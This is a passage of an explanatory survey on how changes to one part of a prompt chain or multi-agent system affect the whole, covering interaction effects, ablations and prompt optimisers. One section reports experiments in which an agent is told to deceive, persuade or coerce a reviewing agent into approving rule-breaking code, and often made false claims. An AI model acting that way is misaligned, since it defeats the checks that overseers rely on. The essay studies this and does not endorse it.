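A Shapley value divides credit for a finished combination of edits and doesn't predict what one edit will do alone. The extraction edit has a Shapley value of +2.5 points, but shipping that edit alone would lose 6 points.

Both calculations need a score for every combination of prompt versions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With two versions of each prompt, *m* prompts give 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations, which is 16 for the four-step refund chain, 1,024 for ten prompts and more than a million for twenty. A developer could limit the work by assuming that only pairs of prompts interact, though this would miss any effect that appears only when three prompts change together. Under that assumption, 56 numbers would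 describe every combination of ten prompts: the baseline, ten single effects and 45 pairwise interactions.

### The assumption that better parts make a better whole

Developers could avoid most of this testing if improving a part never harmed the whole. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) state this assumption precisely in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*. They look for the best assignment of models, rather than prompts, to the calls in a fixed chain. With ten models and six calls, there are a million possible assignments.

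Chen and colleagues assume that improving the performance of one step never lowers success on the whole task. They add two conditions. First, the ranking of models for a step must not depend on which models the other steps use. Second, giving one step a better model must never lower the performance of another step. If both hold and each task has a single best assignment of models to steps, picking the best model for each step in turn finds that assignment.

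Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions don't always hold in practice. When applied to prompts, the second condition fails in the invented refund example, because the new extraction prompt records faults more clearly and this makes the old decision prompt do worse.

The search method, LLMSelector, also needs a score for each step. It gets this by showing a language model every step's output and the right answer, and asking whether a given step led to the mistake. It can combine this judgement with the end-to-end result.

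One test shows why the step scores matter. The first call had to find a numbered question in a table of 200 entries, and the second had to answer it. Every question had the form "What is X + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where the comparison counts as 1 if true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the sum correctly but often picked the wrong question. Using Claude for the first call and Gemini for the second produced the right answer every time.

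A search that changed one model at a time and used only the final score got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both places, because neither change alone raised the score. This is the same problem as in the refund example, but in a working system. LLMSelector avoided it because the judging model gave Claude credit for doing the first step well even when the final answer was still wrong.

The full results compare LLMSelector with the best single model used for every call:

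| Task | Best single model | LLMSelector | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 89% | 95% | 6 |
| Writing a paragraph that includes given concepts | 75% | 84% | 9 |
| Short factual questions | 21% | 28% | 7 |
| Checking factual claims | 65% | 70% | 5 |
| Arithmetic question in a table | 30% | 100% | 70 |
| Riddle in a table | 44% | 100% | 56 |

The two largest gains come from synthetic sets of 100 questions, each made of variations on a single trick question. The gains on the other four are more relevant to ordinary use. They show that mixing models can improve results and that the search finds good mixtures. But they test the assumption only indirectly, because a search can find a good assignment even if the assumption fails for many others. Chen and colleagues did not count how often a better step made the final answer worse.

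Other researchers rely less on this assumption. *Optimas* (2025) describes a method that learns a score for each component and aligns it with the score of the whole system, instead of assuming the two are linked. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) rejects a related assumption, that a right intermediate answer never leads to a worse result than a wrong or missing one. In its experiments, giving a model a wrong intermediate answer sometimes helped more than giving it none, apparently because the wrong answer still gave the later reasoning a structure.

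### Improvements that defeat themselves

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied the same question in systems of separately trained machine-learning models. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better on its own test but a later model worse, even after engineers retrain that model on its new inputs.

They explain how this can happen by dividing the later model's excess error, meaning its error above the lowest possible, into three parts:

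- Upstream error is what remains even if the later model makes the best possible use of its input. It rises when the earlier model discards something the later one needs.
- Approximation error arises when the later model is of a type that can't make the best use of its input, such as a model that can only separate two groups with a straight line.
- Estimation error arises when a good enough model of that type exists but training fails to find it, for instance because there are too few examples.

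An improvement to the earlier model defeats itself if it increases these errors overall.

When two earlier models feed a later one, improving one of them can also make the later model's output worse. The two may make opposite mistakes that the later model has learned to cancel out, so correcting one model leaves the other's mistakes uncancelled. Or the improved model may start to agree with the other on everything, so that the later model no longer receives two different views. Chen and colleagues report a case with language models that resembles this second problem. Three copies of GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer, 8, to a historical question, and the calls that debated the answer did not catch the error. When three different models answered 8, 3 and −18, the debaters correctly chose 3.

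To see whether self-defeating improvements occur in practice, Wu and colleagues built a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images by computing how far each point shifts between them, and other models used those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They then trained the distance model with a different objective, which reduced its average error in the shift from 1.28 to 1.21. They also retrained the detectors.

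With the new distance model, one car detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and another's fell from 33.6 to 32.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were far away. This is an example of upstream error, because the test of the distance model gave credit for accuracy at close range, where it mattered least for car detection. Perfect distances would have raised the first detector's score to 68.1, so better distance estimates can help a great deal, but a lower average error did not guarantee any benefit.

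The pedestrian result had another cause. One detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the new distance model, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance model had improved. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2, so the earlier training had kept the detector from scoring higher with the improved distances.

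The drops in car detection are only about a point, and the other pedestrian detector barely changed on the same measure. The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but it doesn't show that they are common or usually large.

### Parts without specifications

Ordinary programs also consist of parts that feed each other, yet programmers can still test and repair the parts separately. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that specifications make this possible. A specification determines, for any input, whether an output is right. Suppose one part of a tax program computes income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. If the return is wrong, a programmer can check whether each part handled its own input correctly. A deductions part that correctly processed a wrong income figure is not at fault.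 Repairing the income part can't make the program less correct, although it may expose an existing mistake elsewhere.

Developers use machine learning when they can't write such a rule. They accept a model that is right often enough on a set of examples, but they can't infer much from this about any particular input. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a system that captioned a photo "A blender sitting on top of a cake". One model detected a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. A second composed the odd sentence, and a third chose it from 500 candidates. Any of the three could have prevented the caption, so the error can't clearly be attributed to one of them.

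Kästner and colleagues also point out that ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. Two add-ons for a blog may each work as intended, one by turning ":]" into a smiley and the other by turning "[:weather:]" into a forecast. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the ":]" at the end of the weather tag. Each add-on was designed for the blog author's original text, but the second receives text that the first has changed. Kästner and colleagues still accept dividing systems into parts, since nobody can build a complex system otherwise, but they recommend testing the whole as well as the parts and restricting how the parts can affect each other.

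The refund chain is only partly specified, which puts it between the tax program and the caption system. The shop's policy is close to a specification for the decision step, so a tester could say that this step handled the kettle correctly given the facts it received. The extraction step has nothing comparable, because which details matter depends on what the decision prompt does with them. Fixed fields help a little, since code can check that the "condition" field contains something, but it can't check that the field mentions the leak.

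Both 2021 works predate prompt chains, and their examples are image and sensor models. Their argument about inputs applies directly to prompt chains because it holds for any random function that feeds another. Prompt chains also lack specifications, and evaluators again risk testing a part for something the next part does not need. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) applies a similar argument to systems built from prompts, where informal text hides how the parts depend on each other.

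Wu and colleagues found harm even after the later models had been retrained on their new inputs. A prompt stays the same until somebody rewrites it, which makes prompt chains more vulnerable to this kind of harm. But a language model, unlike a car detector, can often understand a reworded or rearranged input without retraining. Theory does not determine which of these differences matters more.

### How large are interactions in real systems?

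If each of the four scores can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the formulas allow an interaction anywhere from −200 to +200 points. Narrowing that range requires facts about the particular system, such as how strongly each step reacts to changes in its input.

Nilayam and Nayak measured how strongly each step reacts to its input by averaging the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If these ratios combine simply, multiplying them along a path predicts how much a change at the start alters the final output. In one company's system, the predictions for two paths came within about 4% of the measured values. The strongest connection in that system enlarged changes by only 13% on average, but one connection in a second system enlarged them ninefold. The ratios measure how much outputs change, not whether they get better or worse, so they can't be converted into interactions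 between success rates. The close match was also for steps in sequence, and they recommend estimating interactions separately where parallel branches meet.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) derives a limit on how far differences between two systems can spread from stage to stage. The limit multiplies a difference at one stage by a constant for each later stage, so it can be tight or useless depending on the constants. To test the limit, researchers would have to run every stage on inputs they control. They cannot do this with the published systems the paper considers, because outsiders can read the intermediate outputs in the logs but cannot replace them and run the remaining stages.

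## Experiments that change one part and measure the rest

Researchers who run a system themselves can change only one part, run the whole system on many cases, and compare the results with those of the unchanged system. The difference is the total effect of the change, including its effects on later steps. Researchers used this design before prompt chains existed.

### Correcting one component at a time

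*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) uses as its test case an image-captioning system that produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The system had three components. A visual detector listed words for an image, a language model much simpler than today's turned the words into captions without access to the image, and a reranker compared the captions with the image and chose one.

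The designers wanted to know which component to improve. Building a better version of each would have taken months, so Nushi and colleagues paid people to simulate the improvements by correcting each component's output. For each of 1,000 images, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, corrected the detector's list of words. The researchers fed the corrected list to the unchanged language model and reranker. In other runs, workers removed clumsy or nonsensical captions from the language model's output, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. When a run combined several corrections, workers made each later correction on output that reflected the earlier ones. Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5.

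| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, although the designers had assumed that the detector mattered most. Testing the detector alone would have supported their assumption, since fewer than half of the objects it listed were right. But the language model could not make full use of better lists, whereas no later component could undo corrections to the reranker's output. Correcting the reranker could only help so much, because workers found no suitable caption among its top ten for 19% of images. The result with all three corrections is higher than perfect reranking alone could reach, because better words and sentences gave the reranker better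 captions to choose from.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and the three corrections together gained 29.1, only 1.6 more, so the effects were close to additive. The components may still have interacted substantially, because the total combines the interactions between each pair of corrections and among all three, and positive and negative interactions can cancel out. Separating them would have required runs with each pair of corrections, but Nushi and colleagues report only the single corrections and the full set.

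The table also shows the gains from near-perfect components, and the next version of any component will probably deliver less. The experiment was a cheap way to find out where to focus effort. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, including $900 for correcting the language model's captions, which produced the smallest gain. The shop with the refund chain could run a similar experiment by having experienced staff correct the extraction step's output for a few hundred old messages, then running the decision and reply prompts on the corrected facts.

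These gains are all averages over 1,000 images. Correcting the detector improved many captions, left others unchanged and made a few worse. Designers can use the averages to decide which component to work on, but to find out which component produced the blender, they would have to rerun that one image with one component's output changed.

### Corrections that did harm

Nushi and colleagues also tested corrections to the detector's object words and activity words separately. When workers corrected only the object words, 69.1% of captions were satisfactory. When they corrected only the activity words, the share was 57.1%, slightly lower than with no correction. Correcting both gave 68.0%, about a point lower than correcting only the object words.

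Improving one component of a system can make the final result worse, which is called a non-monotonic error. In one captioning system, correcting the list of activities passed to the language model sometimes made the captions worse, because the language model failed to fit the correct activities into a sensible sentence. It produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

The 0.7-point drop is seven captions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. But other ratings fit the explanation. After the activity correction, the average score for language fell from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5, and the share of captions that made sense fell from 95.7% to 94.0%.

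Single cases show the mechanism more clearly. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's list wrongly included "computer". When workers removed that word, the language model produced a worse caption, describing a person instead of a teddy bear, because it had learned that a teddy bear with glasses was very unlikely.

A repair to a chain of prompts can do harm if it goes in the wrong place. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost between steps when a chain splits a mathematics problem across several calls. The loss was as high as 40.5 percentage points. The main cause was that later steps no longer had the original problem, and the repair was to show it to them again.

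The position of the repair made a large difference. In chains where one hand-over lost information, showing the problem to the step after that hand-over worked better than showing it to the step before, for all seven models and on both sets of problems. On one set, the earlier repair made all seven models less accurate than no repair did. The models worked on the same problems, so these are not seven independent tests, but such a consistent result is hard to dismiss as chance. It is also stronger evidence of non-monotonic error than the seven captions.

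### Rewriting one prompt

*The Decomposition Tax* also reports tests that changed only the wording of one step. For gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, rewriting one step's instruction raised the chain's loss from 4.5 points to 36.5. In another test, one step wrote a list of items for the later steps to use. Asking it to keep "every relationship stated between" the items reduced the loss for all nine models on one set of problems. The refund chain's extraction step has the same risk, because its list could contain every item and still omit how the items are connected.

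In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) also changed prompts and measured the results, but tested single prompts rather than chains. Each case was one call, and simple code checked the output. One change appended a set of generic rules to the prompt. The table shows how many cases out of 30 passed every check.

| Task | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: with rules | Qwen 2.5: original | Qwen 2.5: with rules |
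|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 0 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Answering from given passages, with citations | 19 | 22 | 26 | 9 |
| Following instructions about format | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |

With Qwen, the rules that fixed the extraction prompt made the prompt that answers from passages much worse. A team that adds the same rules to every prompt in a chain could therefore improve one step and damage another. The experiment doesn't show how the rules would affect a whole chain, because none of its prompts took another prompt's output as input.

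The two large changes for Qwen are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences of two or three cases could be. Both models are small and old, each case ran once, and many cases were variations on a template. The checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so a true answer could fail.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing how one prompt affects another, because they changed one agent's prompt and measured a different agent's decisions. In three of their settings, agent A submits something that breaks the rules, such as code with a known type of security flaw, and agent B approves or rejects it under a written policy. A's prompt tells it to persuade, deceive or coerce B, except in the baseline runs, where A has no instruction to exert undue influence. B's prompt and policy stay the same throughout. They planned 100 runs per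 condition for each pair of models and each scenario.

On average, the instruction to deceive raised B's approval rate by about 31 points, the instruction to persuade by 19 and the instruction to coerce by 6. Testing B alone on plainly worded requests would measure only its baseline approval rate.

Part of the increase came from B having more opportunities to approve. The baseline runs ended at B's first decision, while in the other runs A could keep arguing after a rejection. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but their figures don't show how much of the increase came from the new prompt and how much from the extra turns.

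An agent may also fail to follow its instructions. The persuasion prompt included an instruction not to make things up, but 57% of the persuasion runs in these settings contained a false claim. The 19 points are therefore the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not the effect of honest argument. Dropping the runs with false claims would undermine the comparison. The conditions were comparable because the researchers decided which runs got which prompt, but A's behaviour would decide which runs remained. Similarly, a developer who tests a new extraction prompt in a chain and discards the runs in which it returned malformed output is no longer measuring the effect of switching to that prompt.

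In a fourth setting, two agents, A and B, negotiated a meeting time for their users. Telling A to be persuasive raised the share of runs in which it got its preferred slot from 2.7% to 36.3%. But 34.9% of runs ended with no meeting, most often because A rejected a compromise that B offered. A's average score, which gave half marks for an acceptable slot and nothing for a failed negotiation, hardly changed, even though counting only preferred slots would have shown a large improvement.

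### What the change is compared with

An experiment may need a control besides the unchanged system. In *The Decomposition Tax*, showing a step the original problem also made its prompt longer, which might have helped by itself. So some runs received placebo text that was at least 60% as long as the real addition but contained at most one word of the problem. On the set where the paper reports this test, the placebo recovered none of the lost accuracy.

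Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated earlier text changes how an agent carries out a task. In one group of runs, the agent first read an argument on an unrelated question, such as whether to research climate engineering, and had to commit to the argument's position. In a second group, it first had a neutral exchange with the same number of turns. A third group had no added text. In all three groups, the agent then researched a topic on the web or wrote a program.

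| Average per run | No added text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Web research: sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Programming: time spent coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues report that persuasive text increased the time for web research by 56% compared with neutral text. Compared with no added text, the increase was 15%, and the number of sites was slightly lower. In programming, too, the persuasive runs were close to those with no added text, while the neutral runs differed from both.

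The experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant text can change an agent's later work than that persuasion in particular does. Runs in which the agent had changed its stated opinion also looked much like runs in which it hadn't. The main model, gpt-4.1-nano, is small, and individual runs varied enormously. Still, the result matters for chains that pass the whole conversation from step to step. The refund chain passes a few fixed fields, so stray text has fewer ways to reach the decision.

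### Changing how agents divide the work

Other experiments keep the model and task fixed and vary the number of agents and how they communicate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine at building a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. All nine agents used the same Claude model.

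The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could meet both targets. The safety score was the share of cases the finished program caught. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs scored 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted these gaps from tests of the single agent, and the gap on one task was a poor predictor of the gap on the other.

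The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the differences in score are effects of the arrangement. To explain these differences, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts. It found that teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem. They call this diffusion of responsibility, since each coder looked after only one part of the program. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender. They point out that these shares, unlike the gaps, are not causal estimates, because the researchers did not randomly assign the behaviours.

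In that study, all the agents worked for the same user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a resource. It compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that handles every user's request. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

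Letting agents message each other directly didn't help in another setting, where they booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in 70% with them. Teams without direct messages could still pass on information through shared notes that every agent could read, so the value of a messaging channel depended on what else the system contained.

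A third setting tests a repair. Agents put together a group order, such as a meal, in which one user had made a specific request. The request was in a message to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had often not received the message by the time it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues took runs that had failed and ran them again from the start with one of several changes:

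| Change | Opus 5: request kept | Sonnet 5: request kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

In the first row, nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed. Without that control, a developer would have seen the lead agent rescue 47% of failures and adopted a change that did nothing. Any test of a repair on past failures has this problem, because some of those runs failed by chance. The block on unread messages had a real effect, raising success by about 30 points over a plain rerun.

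An arrangement can also change the group's result without changing how the agents behave individually. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, and the group did best if at least six chose one service and at least two the other. Each agent's prompt contained a random number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and separate for each agent in others. In two of the models, agents picked each service at nearly the same rate in both kinds of group, but the groups' results differed markedly. Agents with the same number tend to make the same choice, while separate numbers spread the choices out. A component test that recorded only how often an agent picks each service would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of group.

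### Do teams amplify errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison of arrangements. They tested five of them on six sets of tasks with up to nine models, and kept the tools, the task prompts and the total computing budget the same. Their measure of "error amplification" varied far more than the success rates:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
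|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Several agents, outputs joined without checking | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Several agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Several agents under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the error amplification figure of 17.2 from the text in the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures create. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because the single agent already failed 53% of the time. Agents that worked without checks failed on 63% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate. Agents under an orchestrator failed about as often as one agent alone. In a statistical model that included all the study's measures, error amplification by itself did not help predict success.

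The averages also obscure large effects in opposite directions. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, an orchestrator with several agents raised success from 35% to 63%. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, the same arrangement lowered success from 57% to 28%. The agents there used their limited budget on messages about steps that one agent could have taken directly.

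A more direct way to study how errors spread is to introduce one deliberately. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that puts a false statement into the first agent's instructions and counts how many agents have adopted it after each message. In chains, the count rises in steps as each agent adopts the error from the one before it. The experiment measures how far an error spreads once it exists, but not how often agents make such errors unprompted or how often an adopted error spoils the final result.

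### Changing two parts together

An experiment that changes one part at a time can't measure an interaction, however many runs it includes. Srinivasan and colleagues provide one of the few cases in which the combined change is also available. They gave some teams a safety lead, a coder with responsibility for the whole program and permission to edit any part of it. For other teams, the manager wrote a document setting out what a safe system must do. A third group had both. The changes in safety score, in points over the plain team and averaged across the five models, allow a calculation of the interaction:

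| Addition to the team | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Interaction | −9.8 | +1.7 |

The transcripts suggest that the two additions had different effects, although their negative interaction on the sepsis task could mean that those effects partly overlap. Adding the lead increased testing and repairs, while the document seems to have made the coders more cautious without changing how often they tested.

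The limits of the scale are a better explanation. For Mythos Preview, the lead alone raised the score by 79 points and the document alone raised it by 54. Those gains add up to 133, but no score can rise by more than 100. Using both raised the score by 84 points, and the interaction was about −48, most of it unavoidable. A negative interaction between two large improvements may therefore show only that the first one left little to improve. The pair was still the most reliable arrangement the researchers tried, and a team that saw only the interaction might have dropped the lead or the document.

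Interactions between a prompt and a model are easier to find, because researchers often repeat an experiment with several models. In the scheduling negotiations of Smith and colleagues, agent A had the same instruction to persuade, regardless of which model played agent B. A's score fell in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as B, which tended to offer compromises that A refused. A's score rose in seven of the twelve pairings with the other two models as B. Whether the new prompt helped A depended on B's model, which A's developer might not control.

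Kim and colleagues also combined stronger and weaker models in one team, on a set of difficult web searches. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong agents solved 42% of the tasks, while a strong orchestrator directing the same agents solved 32%. Each combination was tested on between 50 and 100 tasks, so the 10-point difference could be chance. If it is real, it is a non-monotonic error, since a better model in one position made the whole team worse. The OpenAI and Google models showed no such effect under an orchestrator.

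## What automatic prompt optimisation shows about joint effects

A developer who tested the refund chain's two new prompts one at a time would have rejected both, although together they raised the share of correct refunds from 80% to 90%. Automatic prompt optimisation can avoid this mistake by testing rewrites in combination. A program rewrites a chain's prompts, runs the chain on examples with known final answers, and keeps the rewrites that raise the score. It tries far more combinations than a person would, so its results may provide evidence about how prompts affect each other.

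In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of the main difficulty, which they call the credit assignment problem. They assume that the developer has a chain, a small set of inputs and a way to score final outputs, but no right answers for the intermediate outputs. If the score rises after three prompts have changed, the optimiser has to identify which change caused the rise before it can decide what to rewrite next.

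Changing one prompt at a time makes it clear which change affected the final score. But it is slow, and some changes have no effect on that score until another step has improved. In early trials, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found this method no more effective than the alternatives. Their optimiser, MIPRO, uses a statistical model to predict the score of a combination of prompts from the combinations already tried.

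MIPRO first runs the chain on training inputs and keeps the traces of runs whose final output scored well. Each step's input and output in these traces can then serve as a worked example in that step's prompt. A language model also drafts several instructions for each step. MIPRO tests combinations of examples and instructions on small batches of inputs, uses the results to update its predictions of which combinations will score well, and concentrates on those. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven chains.

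The worked examples rest on the assumption that if a run's final output is good, its intermediate steps were good too. The customer with the cracked kettle lid got the right refund even though the sorting step had labelled the message "unwanted item". MIPRO could use that wrong label as an example of good sorting.

Researchers are still working on the credit problem. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives each agent a separate prompt for every round of a discussion, so the optimiser has to divide credit between rounds as well as between agents.

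### From a wrong answer to a new prompt

Later optimisers also learn from failed runs. In TextGrad, which Lee and colleagues describe as one of the first for chains, one model criticises the final answer, another turns the criticism into suggestions for each step, and a third rewrites the prompts. The suggestions pass backwards through the chain, so a misreading at one step can distort the advice for the steps before it. A step may also get the blame for bad input it received from an earlier step. *TextResNet* (2026) tries to prevent this by labelling part of the feedback as "upstream" and telling the rewriting model to ignore it.

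Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ADOPT*, divide the work differently. They illustrate their method with a chain of two prompts, one that writes search queries and one that answers from the retrieved passages. Asked where the game Angry Birds first launched, the chain answered "iOS and Maemo devices", while the expected answer was "New Zealand". ADOPT handles such a failure in six stages:

1. A language model reads the chain's code, its prompts and the traces of successful runs, and describes how each step affects the final answer. More precise queries, it notes, bring back more relevant passages.
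2. A model compares the wrong answer with the expected one and explains the difference. Here, the chain named devices when the question asked for a place.
3. A model turns this explanation into advice for each step. The query step had searched for where the game "first launched", which could refer to a device or a country.
4. A model writes the output that the step should have produced: "In which country was the Angry Birds game first released".
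5. After collecting such corrected outputs from several failures, ADOPT gives them to an ordinary optimiser for single prompts, which produces several candidates for each step.
6. ADOPT runs the whole chain with different combinations of candidates and keeps the best combination.

It then repeats the process. It estimates each step's Shapley value from the combinations it has tried and generates more candidates for the steps that contributed most.

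The first four stages produce a language model's diagnosis of the cause, but ADOPT doesn't check whether the corrected query would change the answer to the Angry Birds question. The first test comes in the sixth stage, and by then the prompt is only loosely connected to the original diagnosis. The final query prompt in this example doesn't mention countries. It tells the model to analyse the question's type and to use keywords instead of full sentences, although the corrected query was a full sentence. A prompt can therefore raise the score for reasons unrelated to the advice that led to it.

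Zhao and colleagues tested ADOPT on five chains, all using Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Task | Prompts | Unoptimised | Best other optimiser | ADOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting product ratings | 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Questions that need several articles (HotPotQA) | 2 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Checking claims against several articles (HoVer) | 5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
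| Judging the urgency of medical cases | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Detecting harmful memes | 4 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The first row measures how close the predicted ratings were, and the others show accuracy. The gains over the unoptimised chains are large, but a newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that the optimised prompts corrected.

### Interacting prompts or noisy candidates?

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of ADOPT to see what each contributed. Removing the search over combinations reduced accuracy the most, from 0.69 to 0.62 on HotPotQA and from 0.71 to 0.66 on HoVer.

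Interaction would explain the loss. If the best query prompt depends on the wording of the answer prompt, an optimiser that improves each one separately may end up with two that don't work well together. Chance variation in the quality of new candidates would also explain it, because some are worse than the prompts they replace, and a search over combinations rejects these. Zhao and colleagues note that generating candidates is a random process, that locally improved prompts may not combine well, and that keeping the old prompt is sometimes better.

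Chance variation alone could produce a loss of this size. Suppose each of two steps gets one new prompt, which is equally likely to raise or lower the final score by 4 points, and the two effects add up with no interaction. An optimiser that always adopts both new prompts gains nothing on average. One that tests all four combinations and keeps the best gains 4 points on average, because it keeps the old prompt at any step where the new one lowers the score.

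To separate the explanations, the optimiser could choose each step's prompt by its effect on the final score while the other prompts stayed unchanged, then combine the chosen prompts. If this did as well as the search over combinations, the benefit came from rejecting bad candidates, but if the search still did better, the prompts probably interacted. The ablation doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show how much of the 7 points on HotPotQA came from interaction.

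In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly for interactions between prompts. They ran 18,000 evaluations on grids of prompt combinations and used analysis of variance to compare departures from purely additive effects with the variation expected by chance. The ratio of the two, *F*, is about 1 when there is no interaction, and it was below 1 in every test.

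Zhang and colleagues also found that the results of optimisation were noisy. In 72 optimisation runs with Claude Haiku, covering six methods and four tasks, 49% ended with a lower score than the plain prompt. On one task, however, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. They conclude that optimisation helps when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. One good instruction can get the model to use such a format, whatever is in the other prompts.

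This is the best evidence for the noise explanation, but it doesn't rule out interactions in other chains. A grid shows only the interactions among the prompts in it. In the refund example, the interaction came from a new field that one prompt filled and the other read. Rewordings that don't change the format or content of the intermediate output would be unlikely to reveal that kind of interaction. The test also averages over the whole grid, so it might miss a single badly matched pair among many combinations.

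Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, report results that suggest the opposite. In their optimiser, an LLM judge compares the outputs from an old and a new prompt at three points: the agent whose prompt changed, the agents that receive its output, and the end of the system. When the judge compared only the changed agent's own outputs, average accuracy on six sets of problems fell from 70.4% to 67.8%.

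Accuracy fell on all six sets, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The largest drop, from 58% to 51%, was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Just raising the number of failure examples shown to the optimiser from three to five lowered the GPQA score to the same 51%. Without GPQA, the average loss is 1.7 points.

The result also suggests, more narrowly, that an output can look better to a judge without helping the next agent, which makes a component test misleading. This could happen even if the prompts did not interact, meaning that the best wording for each did not depend on the wording of the others.

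Wang and colleagues also scored each agent's candidate prompts again after the other agents' prompts had changed. The overlap between the old and new top choices was only 0.63, where 1 would mean that the best candidate always stayed the best. They attribute the changes to the other agents' new prompts, but they scored candidates on batches of ten examples, and the ranking might have changed on a fresh batch even with every other prompt fixed. Scoring the same candidates twice with nothing else changed would show how much of the instability was chance.

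### Learning a test for each component

If a test of one component could predict the final score, developers could improve steps separately with less risk of making the whole chain worse. *Optimas* tries to learn such tests from the chain's behaviour.

To build a test for one component, Optimas runs the chain up to that component and draws two different outputs from it. It then runs the rest of the chain several times from each output and labels the output with the higher average final score as better. In the refund chain, the extraction step might produce one record that mentions the leak and one that doesn't. If the first leads to correct refunds more often, Optimas labels it as better.

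From many such pairs, Optimas trains a language model to give each output a local score *r*. For a component's input *x*, a better output *y*<sup>+</sup> and a worse output *y*<sup>−</sup>, training minimises the average of

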